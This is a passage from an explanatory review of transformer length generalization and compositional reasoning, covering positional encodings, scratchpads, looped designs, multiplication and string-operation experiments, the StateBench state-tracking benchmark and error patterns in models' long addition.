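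The one-layer solution did worse on longer lists because they contain more consecutive numbers, which were rare in training. The numbers came from a fixed range without repeats, so a longer list has smaller gaps between neighbouring numbers. The solution failed even on short lists if they were made up entirely of consecutive numbers, but this hardly affected its score on random lists of 16, which seldom contain many. Gatmiry and colleagues could steer a network towards either solution by changing the relative size of the starting weights in the two layers.

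A simpler solution can handle longer inputs better than a more complex one. When the researchers trained networks to find the smallest number in a list, those that used only one attention layer did better on longer lists.

### When positions do not carry over

A network may learn the right steps but apply them in the wrong places. The simplest positional encoding learns a separate vector for each position. If training stops at position 32, position 33 has no trained vector, and *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) notes that the encoding is undefined there. Relative encodings avoid this by representing the distance between two tokens. Rotary encoding, which the Llama models use, rotates each token's vectors by an angle that depends on its position. It can be computed for any length, but the same paper cites evidence that it may make models harder to extend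 to longer inputs. Transformers with no positional encoding can still pick up some information about order because each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it.

*A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026) works out when a single attention head will stay correct on longer inputs. With relative encodings, the head must nearly always look back by the same distance. "Look at the previous token" meets this condition because the distance is always one. Addition doesn't, because the distance between matching digits changes with the length of the numbers. The units digits are three characters apart in 47+38 but five apart in 4726+1385, so a network trained to look three characters back will pair the wrong digits in the longer sum.

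The best positional encoding depended on the task in Altabaa and colleagues' experiments. Relative encodings extended one-hop lookup to longer inputs. Sinusoidal encoding, a fixed pattern of waves, worked for looking up a symbol by its position when that position was among the first 20. For brackets with no depth limit, only a network without positional encoding succeeded. The networks in each comparison were trained on the same data, so these differences came from the encoding. Sun's comparison of two ways of handling position in program traces, described earlier, had a similar result.

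### Position labels designed for the task

One remedy is to choose position labels that fit the task. For addition, the units digits of both numbers can share one label, the tens digits another, and so on. The network can then learn to add digits with the same label, however far apart they are. Altabaa and colleagues credit earlier teams with extending addition to longer numbers by changing the position labels, which suggests that their own networks' failure at addition isn't a basic limit of transformers.

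*Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (Ito, Puri and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to nested expressions such as ((1 AND 0) OR (1 AND 1)). The labels record how deeply each operation is nested. On each pass, the network evaluates the operations that are ready, then runs the same layers again on the simplified expression. After training on expressions one or two levels deep, a network with only 280 adjustable parameters gave exact answers at any depth.

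This approach requires designers who already know the structure of the task. The network of Ito and colleagues works only on well-formed expressions with every bracket written out. The labels mark which operations to do next, so the designers supply much of the procedure and training adds only a small part.

### Training alongside a longer task

In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) kept the position labels unchanged and added related tasks to the training data. Transformers trained only to add numbers of up to 16 digits, written with the units first, could not add longer numbers. The researchers then trained the same kind of network to also do two parts of addition on numbers of up to 32 digits. One part was to add each column and ignore the carries, and the other was to mark where the carries occur. The best of these networks could do full addition on numbers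 approaching 32 digits.

Addition did not improve when the extra task was to copy the first of two long numbers, so longer inputs alone were not enough. The gain was greatest when the extra task's maximum length was between half and twice the main task's. Results varied a lot between seeds, and even within one training run, accuracy on sums of 17 to 32 digits kept rising and falling. The benefit tends to stop near the length of the longest inputs in the extra task, so this method lets the model handle longer inputs but still leaves a limit.

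Pretraining on ordinary text may also help. Cai and colleagues took versions of a small language model from different points in its pretraining and taught each one to add. The versions with more pretraining handled longer inputs, even though the model could hardly do these sums before it was taught.

### Hiding the earlier steps

Writing out intermediate steps makes parity much easier to learn. If the network writes the parity of the first symbol, then of the first two, and so on, each step depends only on the previous result and the next symbol. But a network that learns to write out steps can still fail on longer inputs. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, trained a transformer to follow paths through graphs by writing down each point it reached. It quickly learned paths of six steps but failed on paths of twelve, although the graphs were no larger.

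The researchers think the network had come to depend on the number of steps in its training examples, because each new step can attend to all the earlier ones. Their inductive scratchpad hides every earlier step except the most recent and renumbers the positions, so the network receives the fortieth step in the same form as any other. With this change, the network could follow the twelve-step paths.

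With the inductive scratchpad, networks trained on parity problems of up to 30 symbols could solve problems of up to 50 or 55, depending on the seed. On addition, one version went from 10 digits in training to 18, and another went from 4 to 26 but needed a less natural way of writing the numbers. Abbe and colleagues also had to put random spaces or extra tokens in the inputs so that the networks could find the right digits, which is another example of the positional problem. These gains are real, but they have limits, so the networks did not learn a procedure that works at every length.

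### Why looped transformers break down

Looping lets a network take more steps on a longer problem, but the looped transformers that Liang and colleagues built worked only slightly beyond their training range. They looked inside both designs to find out why the models failed on longer chains of relations.

The first design keeps its current result in one place and updates it after each step. On inputs of 30 tokens, it got only 5.5% of the steps between 12 and 19 right. When the researchers replaced the vector holding the current result with the matching one from a 20-token version of the same problem, accuracy on the next step rose to 83.6%. The network could still perform the step, but its stored result had deteriorated.

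In the second design, each result is stored at a different position, and a result can stay readable but take a form that the next step cannot use. After a few extra rounds, the researchers could still identify one stored entity 97% of the time, but the probability that the network gave to the correct next entity had fallen from 0.65 to 0.04. Adding a particular vector to the stored result raised that probability to 0.70.

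Neither design could reliably recover from a mistake. The first overwrites its earlier results, and the second keeps them in a form it can no longer use. A single error therefore tends to make every later step wrong, and errors become more likely as the chain goes on.

### Keeping the loop on track

Two designs try to prevent this deterioration. In *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a looped transformer on networks of sums in which some values depend on others. They supervised its intermediate results, trained it to correct mistakes, and converted its internal state into a fixed set of symbols after each round so that small errors could not build up. After training on problems with up to 32 values, the full design perfectly solved problems several times larger, in tests that went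 up to 128 values. Transformers that had learned to write out ordinary traces deteriorated quickly beyond their training range.

In *PAR*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) adapted a small pretrained model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, by looping the middle 8 of its 24 layers. The model had to track five items as they moved between five boxes. The researchers trained it to predict each item's position after one move in the first round, after two moves in the second, and so on. They also rescaled its internal vectors after every round to stop them from growing or shrinking. After training on at most 32 moves, the model located all five items correctly in 95.5% of tests with 512 moves, averaged over six seeds. The same model trained to write out every step got 100% at 32 moves, 36% at 64 and 0.8% at 512, which is no better than random guessing.

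Both changes were necessary. In a version of the task with at most 16 moves in training, the model without rescaling failed before the inputs reached twice the training length. It did little better when the researchers rescaled the vectors but asked for the final answer in every round.

The method still has weaknesses. The model must stop at the right time, because a few extra rounds at 512 moves reduce its accuracy to almost zero. Wang and colleagues trained it to signal when it had finished, and it still got 92.9% right using this signal. Larger models were less dependable. On the version with 16 training moves, the best seed of a 7-billion-parameter model got every test right at 256 moves, but the average over three seeds was 81%. The method also did poorly at finding paths in graphs, where each round has no single correct result.

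Earlier learning can also keep a model from adopting a procedure that works on longer inputs. In one test, Wang and colleagues took a model that could already track 16 moves in a single pass and trained it to process one move per round. This training should have let it handle longer sequences, but the model kept its single-pass method and failed at about 1.4 times the training length.

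## Can a model that knows each step combine the steps in new ways?

A person who can multiply single digits, add and carry has every skill needed to multiply large numbers. A transformer may get each of those steps right and still fail when a problem needs more of them or needs them in a new order. Dziri, Lu and colleagues argued in *Faith and Fate* (2023) that this usually happens, because transformers match fragments of computations from their training data and do not learn to combine steps.

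### Matching fragments of earlier computations

Dziri and colleagues represented each problem as a computation graph, a diagram that links each intermediate value to the values used to calculate it. In the graph for 7 × 49, 7 and 9 link to 63, which gives the digit 3 and a carry of 6. Then 7 and 4 link to 28, and adding the carry gives 34, so the product is 343. The graph's depth is the length of its longest chain of links, which is the number of steps that must happen one after another.

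Researchers tested models on multiplication, on a logic puzzle about who lives in which house, and on a selection problem in which the model picks numbers from a list to get the highest total without picking two neighbours. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time. Lack of practice might have explained this, so the researchers trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication questions, 142,000 selection problems and 41,000 puzzles. It became nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes in the training data but failed on larger ones. Neither adding worked steps to the training examples nor making 60 passes through the multiplication data, at a cost of $50,000, changed this.

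To test for fragment matching, the researchers checked whether the computation leading to each value in the model's working also appeared in the training data. They found many more matches in problems the model got right. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because wrong answers usually involve a miscalculated value. The training data contained only correct calculations, so wrong answers would have fewer matches whatever method the model used.

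The model's written steps contained at least one error in 82.3% of its correct answers to products of a four-digit and a two-digit number, a size missing from the training data. The model can't have reached those answers by simply carrying out the steps as written. Dziri and colleagues suggest that it had memorised many products during pretraining.

They also argued that errors make failure on long problems almost inevitable. Suppose a model gets each step wrong with probability *ε*, and a computation that has gone wrong gets back on track with probability at most *c* per step. If *s*<sub>*n*</sub> is the probability of being right after *n* steps, then

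*s*<sub>*n*</sub> ≤ (1 − *ε*)*s*<sub>*n*−1</sub> + *c*(1 − *s*<sub>*n*−1</sub>).

As *n* grows, the upper limit on *s*<sub>*n*</sub> approaches *c* / (*c* + *ε*). With an error rate of 1% and a recovery rate of 0.1%, a model solves at most about 9% of very long problems correctly. But like the horizon-length formula described earlier, this limit applies even to a model that uses the right method with occasional errors, so it is not evidence of fragment matching.

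### Why the middle digits of a product are hard

Later work on multiplication located the difficulty more precisely. Each column of a long multiplication adds the products of one or more pairs of digits, plus any carry. In 12 × 34, the units column is 2 × 4 = 8. The tens column is 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, which gives 0 and a carry of 1. The hundreds column is 1 × 3 plus the carry, which makes 4, so the product is 408.

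Multiplying two four-digit numbers involves sixteen pairs of digits, and ten of them can affect the thousands digit of the product. Four are in the thousands column, and the other six are in the columns to its right and can affect it through carries. The digits at the ends of the product are easier. The last digit depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and the first digit depends mostly on their first digits. Dziri and colleagues found that models learn these patterns, which let them get the ends of a product right without doing the whole multiplication.

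Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained two small transformers with the same two-layer design on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers. One, trained only on questions and answers, got about 1% of products entirely right, even on its training data, although 81% of its digits were correct. It learned the three lowest digits and the highest one but never the four in between. A 12-layer version did no better.

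The other network first trained on examples that included the partial products and running totals. After each pass through the data, the researchers deleted eight more tokens of these steps, until only the questions and answers were left. The network then got all 1,000 test products right without writing any steps.

Bai and colleagues tested what the networks had learned by changing one digit of a question at a time and measuring the effect on each digit of the answer. In the successful network, each answer digit responded to the input digits that should affect it, but in the failed network, the middle answer digits did not respond to some of those inputs.

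The successful network's attention patterns showed that first-layer heads each picked out a pair of digits and stored information about their product at an earlier position in the text. When the network was about to produce an answer digit, second-layer heads collected the products it needed from those positions.

The failed network had the same design, so it could have done this too, but it did not learn to during training. The researchers then trained a network without worked steps and required it to predict the running total for each column as well as the answer digit. This raised its accuracy to 99%. All these tests used four-digit numbers, the size in the training data, so they show that a small transformer can learn to multiply numbers of that size, but not that it has a procedure that works for other sizes.

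### Multiplication on a grid

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that the distance between dependent digits in multiplication comes from writing the two numbers as a one-dimensional string. If the numbers run along two sides of a grid, every step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells. Wei therefore rejects the view that multiplication is hard because each digit depends on distant ones.

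Wei's grid uses binary numbers, and each cell starts with the product of one bit from each number. At every step, values move one cell diagonally towards the first column, and carries in that column move down one row. For 3 × 3, or 11 × 11 in binary, the first column starts as 1, 1, 0, 0. It becomes 1, 2, 1, 0, then 1, 0, 2, 0 and finally 1, 0, 0, 1, which is binary for 9.

Wei trained a neural cellular automaton, a small network that updates each cell from its neighbours and repeats the update as often as needed. It had 321 parameters and trained on numbers of 2 to 6 bits. In tests, it made no mistakes on numbers of up to 4,096 bits (more than 1,200 decimal digits). Wei tested 50 pairs at each of the larger sizes, so the failure rate at any one size could be as high as 6%.

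Transformers did not benefit from the grid in the same way, so the one-dimensional string can't be the only obstacle. They learned to predict a single update with 100% accuracy in training, but when Wei fed their outputs back in to compute the next update, accuracy fell to zero on grids larger than those in training. Wei attributes this to attention, which spreads its weights over all the cells and so behaves differently when the grid grows.

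The automaton's designer also supplied much of the procedure, as Ito and colleagues did with the position labels they designed for nested expressions. The grid contains every product of two bits from the start, in the right place, and the training data supplied the correct next grid for each update. At a fixed size, there are remedies other than changing the representation. Wei cites work by Qiu and colleagues that used a combination of training techniques to raise accuracy on products of five-digit numbers from 0% to 99.9%.

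### Rotating and shifting letters

Multiplication combines several difficulties, so simpler operations make it easier to test whether a model can combine familiar steps. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) built DataAlchemy, a test environment in which transformers learn operations on short strings of letters. Rotation replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, going back to A after Z. A shift moves the first letter to the end. When asked to rotate APPL and then shift it, a model should give NCCY as the intermediate step and CCYN as the answer.

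The networks were perfect on pairs of operations they had trained on. In one test, both operations had appeared in training but never as that pair, and only 0.01% of outputs were entirely right. The same outputs had a BLEU score of 0.69. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, compares short runs of tokens in an output with those in the correct text, and a perfect match scores 1. An output with the right intermediate string and the wrong answer can still score well.

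A revised version of the paper adds a third operation, which reverses the string. The table gives the share of intermediate strings and final answers that were exactly right.

| Pairs in training | Pair in the test | Correct steps | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate–rotate, rotate–shift, shift–rotate | Shift–shift | 100% | 0.01% |
| Rotate–shift, shift–rotate, shift–shift | Rotate–rotate | 100% | 0.01% |
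| Rotate–shift | Shift–rotate | 0% | 100% |
| Shift–rotate | Rotate–shift | 0% | 100% |
| Shift–reverse, reverse–shift, reverse–reverse | Shift–shift | 6.7% | 10.3% |
| Shift–reverse, reverse–shift, shift–shift | Reverse–reverse | 100% | 9.2% |
| Shift–reverse | Reverse–shift | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse–shift | Shift–reverse | 0% | 0% |

Rotating APPL by 13 places should give NCCY, and rotating it again should give back APPL. According to Zhao and colleagues, the networks instead copied the most similar pair from training, rotate then shift. They wrote NCCY correctly, then shifted it and answered CCYN. The trace contains only one intermediate string, so "100% correct steps" means that the networks did the first operation correctly, even though they failed at the second.

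Even the 0.01% of correct answers came from coincidences. For the string ANAN, rotating twice gives the same result as rotating and then shifting, so a network that uses the wrong pair of steps still gets the right answer. This is true of 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings, or about 0.006%.

The opposite result, wrong steps with right answers, occurs because the two operations can be done in either order. Rotation changes each letter regardless of its position, and a shift moves letters regardless of what they are, so the answer is the same whichever comes first. When a network trained only on rotate–shift is asked to shift APPL and then rotate it, it writes NCCY as the first step instead of PPLA but still reaches CCYN. It can therefore get every answer right while ignoring the order in the question.

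Zhao and colleagues call such traces unfaithful, but this test shows only that they are invalid for the order of operations in the question. The network may well have used the NCCY it wrote to work out CCYN. Reversing and then shifting generally gives a different result from shifting and then reversing, and when the researchers swapped the order, the networks got every answer wrong.

The researchers found much the same problem in two larger pretrained models after fine-tuning them on narrow data from these tasks. On a new pair of familiar operations, LLaMA3-8B got 8.5% of outputs entirely right and Qwen3-14B got 0.01%. After training only on problems with two operations, both models got 0% right on problems with one operation. On problems with three, LLaMA3-8B got 0% right and Qwen3-14B got 0.26%.

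### What the error bound implies

Zhao and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution, and they support this with a mathematical bound on the error:

test error ≤ training error + 2*B* × TV + *B*√(ln(1/*δ*) / (2*n*)).

Here, *B* is the largest possible error on one example, *n* is the number of training examples, and the bound is meant to hold with probability at least 1 − *δ*. TV stands for total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of examples. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

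The bound is an upper limit, so a larger TV allows more error but doesn't imply it. Once TV reaches one half, 2*B* × TV is at least *B*, the maximum possible error, so any model satisfies the bound.

In the main tests, TV was at its maximum. If all the training strings have four letters and all the test strings have five, the set of four-letter strings has probability 1 in training and 0 in the test, so TV is 1. The same is true when the test uses only a new pair of operations. The bound therefore can't distinguish a small change from a large one, or a network that fails on longer strings from one that handles them perfectly. Since errors lie between 0 and *B*, the factor of 2 could be 1, but the bound would still allow any error when TV is 1.

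Another gap in the proof is that the last term of the bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to a model chosen independently of the *n* examples. But the model is trained to fit those examples, so its error on them can be misleadingly low.

The experiments are better evidence than the bound, but in some of them the networks could not have succeeded. Zhao and colleagues trained some networks only on rotating twice, then tested them on shifting. The networks got 0% right, but nothing in their training showed what the label for a shift meant. Sun's networks had the same problem with line numbers they had never seen. Similarly, training a network only on four-letter strings doesn't show it that strings can have other lengths.

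### Two operations may be too few

The fairest test includes both operations in training but leaves out one ordered pair of them. Two operations make only four ordered pairs, so the network trains on three. It can learn these as three separate rules, one for each pair of labels, and nothing in the training data favors treating the operations as reusable parts.

Zhao and colleagues also found that fine-tuning could easily fix the failure. Networks quickly learned a new pair when it made up only 0.015% of the fine-tuning data. They took this as further evidence that success depends on having similar examples in training. But so few examples can't cover hundreds of thousands of possible strings, so the networks must have learned a general rule from them. That would be much easier if the networks could reuse what they already knew about the operations.

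In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) got much better results with more operations and more varied training data. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model, Qwen3-4B, on five operations on strings of Greek letters: reversing the string, replacing certain letters with others, doubling each letter, removing consecutive repeats, and moving the first letter to the end. The training set had 4,000 problems with one operation, 600 with three and 400 with five. In each experiment, one of the five operations appeared only in the single-operation problems.

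The model could usually still use that operation in longer chains. When the operation was reversal, it got 99.5% of three-step chains and 87% of nine-step chains right. Doubling was hardest, at 94% and 67%. Some test chains may not have included the operation. If the researchers chose operations evenly, about 87% of nine-step chains would include it, so the model would have got at least 62% of the nine-step chains with doubling right, even if it got every chain without doubling right.

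By contrast, Zhao and colleagues found only 0.01% for Qwen3-14B, a larger model in the same family, so pretraining alone can't explain the better result. More likely causes are the larger number of operations, the examples of each operation on its own, and the mix of lengths.

Accuracy also depended on the format of the written steps. In the full format, every step repeated the current string and listed the operations still to do. When Liang and colleagues left out part of this information, average accuracy on seven-step chains fell from 85% to 68%.

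They also proved another kind of bound, which limits the error on a whole chain to the sum of the errors on its steps, multiplied by a factor that depends on how many tokens each step takes. A chain that never occurred in training can therefore have a low error limit if its steps are familiar. This bound is also loose, because the factor is more than twice the number of tokens per step. The errors on individual steps must be tiny for the bound to be useful.

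### Learning the steps is not enough

Training on single steps alone worked much less well. The model got 92% of three-step chains right but only 22% of nine-step chains, whereas a constant error rate per step would have given 77%. When trained on about the same number of steps arranged in chains of three, it got 79% of nine-step chains right.

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar difference with reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for correct final answers. One task was to update a list. A single-step problem might be to insert 4 at position 2 of [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A combined problem might continue by deleting the item at position 0 and inserting 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

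Training on single operations improved performance on them but did little for combined problems, especially those that switched between insertion and deletion. Training on combined problems improved performance on both. This held for Qwen3-4B-Instruct and two models from other families.

The gap was largest on problems that split into branches and later merged the results. Every version of the model was nearly perfect on the individual steps, but on long problems the accuracy of the version trained on single steps fell almost to zero. The version trained on combined problems did better, but its accuracy also declined sharply as problems got longer.

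He and colleagues give two reasons for this. Errors accumulate over a chain of steps, and the chain produces intermediate states that may never occur in single-step training. Their results are compatible with those of Liang and colleagues, whose best models had all trained on some combined problems. A model seems to need training on combined problems, but those problems don't have to include every step it will later combine.

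### Combining facts without writing them down

The model needed written steps in the experiments with Greek letters. When reversal appeared only in single-operation problems and the model had to answer directly, it got 54% of three-step chains and 5.5% of nine-step chains right. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines why combining steps inside the network is difficult.

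Each question required two facts. For example, answering "What is the home town of Ada's teacher?" requires knowing that Ada's teacher is Ben and that Ben's home town is Oslo. The network had to recall both facts from its weights, whereas the lookup tasks described earlier provided the information in the input.

Researchers trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 invented facts and 273,600 questions that each combined two of those facts. The questions used only 95% of the facts, and the other 5% appeared only on their own. The network learned to answer new questions built from the 95%, and after longer training it could also answer many questions in which only the first fact came from the 5%. When the second fact came from the 5%, it did little better than chance, although it had learned that fact.

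The reason is where the network looks up each fact. When a question needs one fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only convert it into an output. In a two-fact question, the lower layers find Ben, and the upper layers must then find Ben's home town. The upper layers learn to look up facts that serve as the second step in training questions, but training never requires them to look up facts that appear only on their own.

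Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by training the upper layers directly on the missing facts, using internal vectors as inputs. The network then did much better on the questions it had failed. They also tried a looped design, in which the upper four layers share their weights with the lower four, so the second pass can use the same stored facts as the first. Accuracy rose to 97% when only the second fact came from the 5%, and to 84% when both did.

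The looped design worked less well in a network based on Llama, where the same two figures were 83% and 54%. On natural-language facts from Wikidata, a public database, that network scored 74% and 62%. Writing down the intermediate answer should also help, because the network could then look up Ben's home town as a single fact.

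## Where do the strongest current models still fail?

Most of the networks described so far were small and trained on a single kind of task. The strongest models of 2026 are far larger and can reason at length before they answer. As Bolton, Tilaye and Day note in *Close enough?* (2026), AI systems have resolved some of the mathematician Paul Erdős's open conjectures and produced a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Models of the same generation still lose track of long lists of swaps and get some long sums wrong, so how hard a task is for people does not predict whether a model will fail at it.

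### Four kinds of update

StateBench, a benchmark introduced in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), tests state tracking, the skill needed to follow cups through a list of swaps. Each problem gives starting values to between 2 and 16 variables, then lists from 8 to 64,000 updates. There are four levels of difficulty, which correspond to four ways of assigning a value to a variable in a computer program:

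- Write once. The variable gets a value and keeps it, as in "let x = 4".
- Overwrite. The variable can get a new value later, such as x = 4 and then x = 2.
- Increment. The new value depends on the old one, as in x = x + 5.
- Swap. Two variables exchange their values.

StateBench's levels come from a 1965 theorem by Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes, which shows that any system with a finite number of states can be built by linking a few types of simple component. Each level allows more of these types than the one before.

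Each problem starts as a swap version, in which each swap takes three lines and uses a temporary variable. The other three versions are derived from it. The increment version replaces each copied value with an addition that has the same result. The overwrite version writes the copied value itself. In the write-once version, every line repeats the variable's starting value.

Suppose that a = 3, b = 8 and t = 0, and that numbers start again at 0 after 9. A single swap of a and b then has these four versions:

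| Version | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 | Final a and b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | t = a | a = b | b = t | 8 and 3 |
| Increment | t = t + 3 | a = a + 5 | b = b + 5 | 8 and 3 |
| Overwrite | t = 3 | a = 8 | b = 3 | 8 and 3 |
| Write once | t = 0 | a = 3 | b = 8 | 3 and 8 |

All four versions have the same number of variables, and the same variables change in the same places, so any difference in accuracy must come from the kind of update. However long the list is, a model can solve the write-once version by finding any line that assigns a value to the variable it is asked about, and the overwrite version by finding the last such line.

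Increments and swaps require much more. A model has to add up all the increments since a variable last received a fixed value, and it has to trace each swapped value as it passes from one variable to another. A source problem has at most 64 updates that assign a fixed value, so the longest problems consist almost entirely of swaps. The longest chain of dependent updates has about 21,300 links in the increment problems and 32,100 in the swap problems.

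Increment and swap problems are also much more sensitive to small changes. The median share of steps at which changing a variable's value could change the final result was 76% for increments and 75% for swaps, compared with 8% for write-once and overwrite problems. By the same measure, CruxEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, has clusters of programs with very low and very high sensitivity. Real code therefore includes both easy and hard kinds of tracking.

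### Networks trained on StateBench

The researchers trained networks with 275 million parameters on problems of 8 to 256 updates, then tested them on problems of up to 64,000 updates. Transformers learned write-once and overwrite problems well at the training lengths. Those without positional encoding got worse as soon as problems exceeded 256 updates, while those with rotary encoding worked up to about ten times the training length. The transformers did not fully learn swap problems, even at the training lengths.

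Networks made of Gated DeltaNet layers did much better with the same data. Gated DeltaNet is a recurrent design that reads the input one token at a time and updates a memory of fixed size. These networks perfectly solved write-once, overwrite and increment problems 250 times longer than any in training. They also learned swaps perfectly at the training lengths, and one version could handle swap problems about ten times longer. Hybrids of the two designs did about as well as the recurrent networks.

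The training data therefore contained enough information for a network to learn three of the four kinds of update and apply them at far greater lengths. The transformers' failure on these must come from their design or from how they learn. Training on the swap problems in order of increasing sensitivity slightly improved transformers with rotary encoding at the training lengths and made almost no difference to the other networks.

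### The same problem in six formats

The researchers also tested pretrained models on StateBench without training them on it. The two largest were Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter transformer, and a hybrid of the same size. The models chose among five possible final states, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

Each problem came in six formats. One looked like computer code, and four others described spreadsheet cells, painted cubes, coloured lights or people moving between rooms. The same line of a swap is "Copy the current contents of cell B1 into scratch cell" in the spreadsheet format and "Taylor moves to Bob's current location" in the rooms format. The sixth format imitated RULER, an existing test of long inputs, by hiding statements about "magic numbers" in unrelated text.

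Both 7-billion-parameter models did well on write-once problems and got about 90% of overwrite problems right, but they did no better than guessing on swaps at any length. These are each model's best scores across the six formats, so they overstate how well it would do on a format chosen in advance.

Small models were nearly perfect on write-once problems in the RULER format but close to guessing when the same problems were about spreadsheet cells. The 7-billion-parameter models also handled longer inputs better in the RULER format. A model that extracted the updates and applied a general procedure to them would do equally well in every format, so these models' success depended partly on familiar wording.

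### Frontier models on StateBench

Four recent commercial models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, took a harder version of the test, in which they had to write out the final state with no options to choose from. All four did well on write-once and overwrite problems. On increments and swaps, their accuracy fell to chance, which is close to zero in this version, once the inputs reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. The longest problems have up to about 15 tokens per update, so this range corresponds to several hundred to several thousand updates.

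The paper does not report how much reasoning the models were allowed or whether they could run code. Writing just ten tokens for each of 5,000 swaps would take 50,000 tokens, and a model with a smaller allowance would have to skip steps or guess. The same question comes up with the Tower of Hanoi puzzles in the next section.

Occasional errors could also produce a score near zero. A model that gets 99.9% of updates right would solve fewer than 1% of problems with 5,000 dependent updates, according to the horizon-length formula. The StateBench result shows that these models cannot yet reliably track long sequences of increments or swaps in the conditions tested, but it does not explain why they fail.

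Other tests give very different estimates of how long a sequence models can follow. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) includes puzzles that involve swapping neighbouring items in a row of 8, 12 or 16. It puts the depth limit at 31 steps for o3-mini, 29 for o3 and 27 for Claude Opus 4.5. The reasoning models ran at medium effort, so their limits may be higher.

In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), one model followed a shuffled chain of words, each pointing to the next, through about 300 links. Another was 97% accurate when applying 320 updates to a simple machine. Following pointers requires tracking only one word, whereas the row puzzles involve the positions of up to 16 items, which may explain some of the difference. The number of steps a model can follow therefore means little unless we know the task.

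### Adding long numbers without showing the work

Addition shows more closely how models fail, because each wrong digit can be compared with the calculation that should have produced it. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google, tested six models on sums of two numbers of equal length. Each model was given 100 random sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits, or 10,000 in total. The prompt gave the sum and added "Write just the answer." The study does not report how much hidden reasoning the models did before answering.

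The researchers counted a response as right if any number in it was the correct sum. Even with this lenient scoring, every model became much less accurate as the numbers being added got longer, and most already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits.

Many of the wrong answers fit one of two patterns. In a misalignment error, the model adds digits with different place values. For example, 555,555 + 123,456 is 679,011. If the model shifts the first number one place to the left, it adds 5,555,550 and 123,456 and gets 5,679,006. The researchers counted an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched a sum shifted by up to ten places. A random answer would do so about 0.002% of the time.

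A close-carry error involves a column whose total, including any carry it receives, is either 9, just too small to produce a carry, or 10, just large enough. In 5,273 + 1,526, the tens column is 7 + 2 = 9, so the answer is 6,799. A model that wrongly carries a 1 gives 6,899. In 5,273 + 1,432, the tens column is 7 + 3 = 10, so the answer is 6,705. A model that misses the carry gives 6,605.

Together, the two patterns explain 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Most of Claude's errors were close carries, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly erred by misaligning the numbers.

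Carries are difficult for a model that writes only the answer, leftmost digit first, because it must determine whether a carry will arrive from the right before it has written any of the digits there. Totals near 10 may cause trouble because the network represents the incoming carry as a continuous quantity and rounds it down, an explanation Bolton and colleagues describe from work by Wen and colleagues. For the hundreds column of 5,273 + 1,526, this quantity is 9/10 + 9/100 = 0.99, so a little noise could turn the correct carry of 0 into a 1. When Bolton and colleagues tested this explanation on multiplication in small models, it did not fit the errors.

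### Why the number of digits matters in threes

The misalignment errors of some models depend on how the tokenizer splits numbers. GPT-5's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. GPT-5 was significantly more accurate when the numbers' length was a multiple of three, which leaves no shorter token at the end, so it could add longer numbers more accurately than shorter ones.

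Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, which also appear to use groups of three digits, most often shifted a number by three places. The Gemini and Gemma models, which use single-digit tokens, usually shifted it by one and tended to make more misalignment errors overall. The schoolbook procedure for addition works the same way on a 31-digit number as on a 33-digit one, so GPT-5's pattern is evidence that its method depends on how the number is written.

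### Independent errors in a 60-digit sum

Close-carry errors look more like random slips. Bie and colleagues model them with the formula for independent errors described earlier, but count only the close carries as steps. If a network gets each close carry wrong with probability *p*, it gets a sum with *n* of them right with probability

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

About a fifth of columns are close carries, totalling 9 or 10. Two random digits add up to 8, 9 or 10 with probabilities of 0.09, 0.10 and 0.09, and about half of all columns receive a carry. A column therefore totals 9 with probability 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.095. A total of 10 is equally likely, which brings the sum to 0.19.

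A 60-digit sum thus has about 12 close carries. If the network gets 1% of them wrong, it has a 0.99<sup>12</sup> ≈ 89% chance of getting the whole sum right. That chance falls to 54% at a 5% error rate and 28% at 10%. To get 99% of 60-digit sums right, the network can get at most about one in 1,200 close carries wrong.

To test the model, the researchers selected sums with exactly 15 close carries and counted how many each network got right before its first error. The results were often close to the prediction, especially for Gemma 3 27B. Several networks did better than predicted on the last close carry, so the errors were not entirely independent.

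This suggests that the networks have learned a mostly correct method for carrying but apply it unreliably. Misalignment is a more basic failure, because a model that pairs the wrong digits will get the sum wrong even if it carries perfectly.

### Newer models with room to reason

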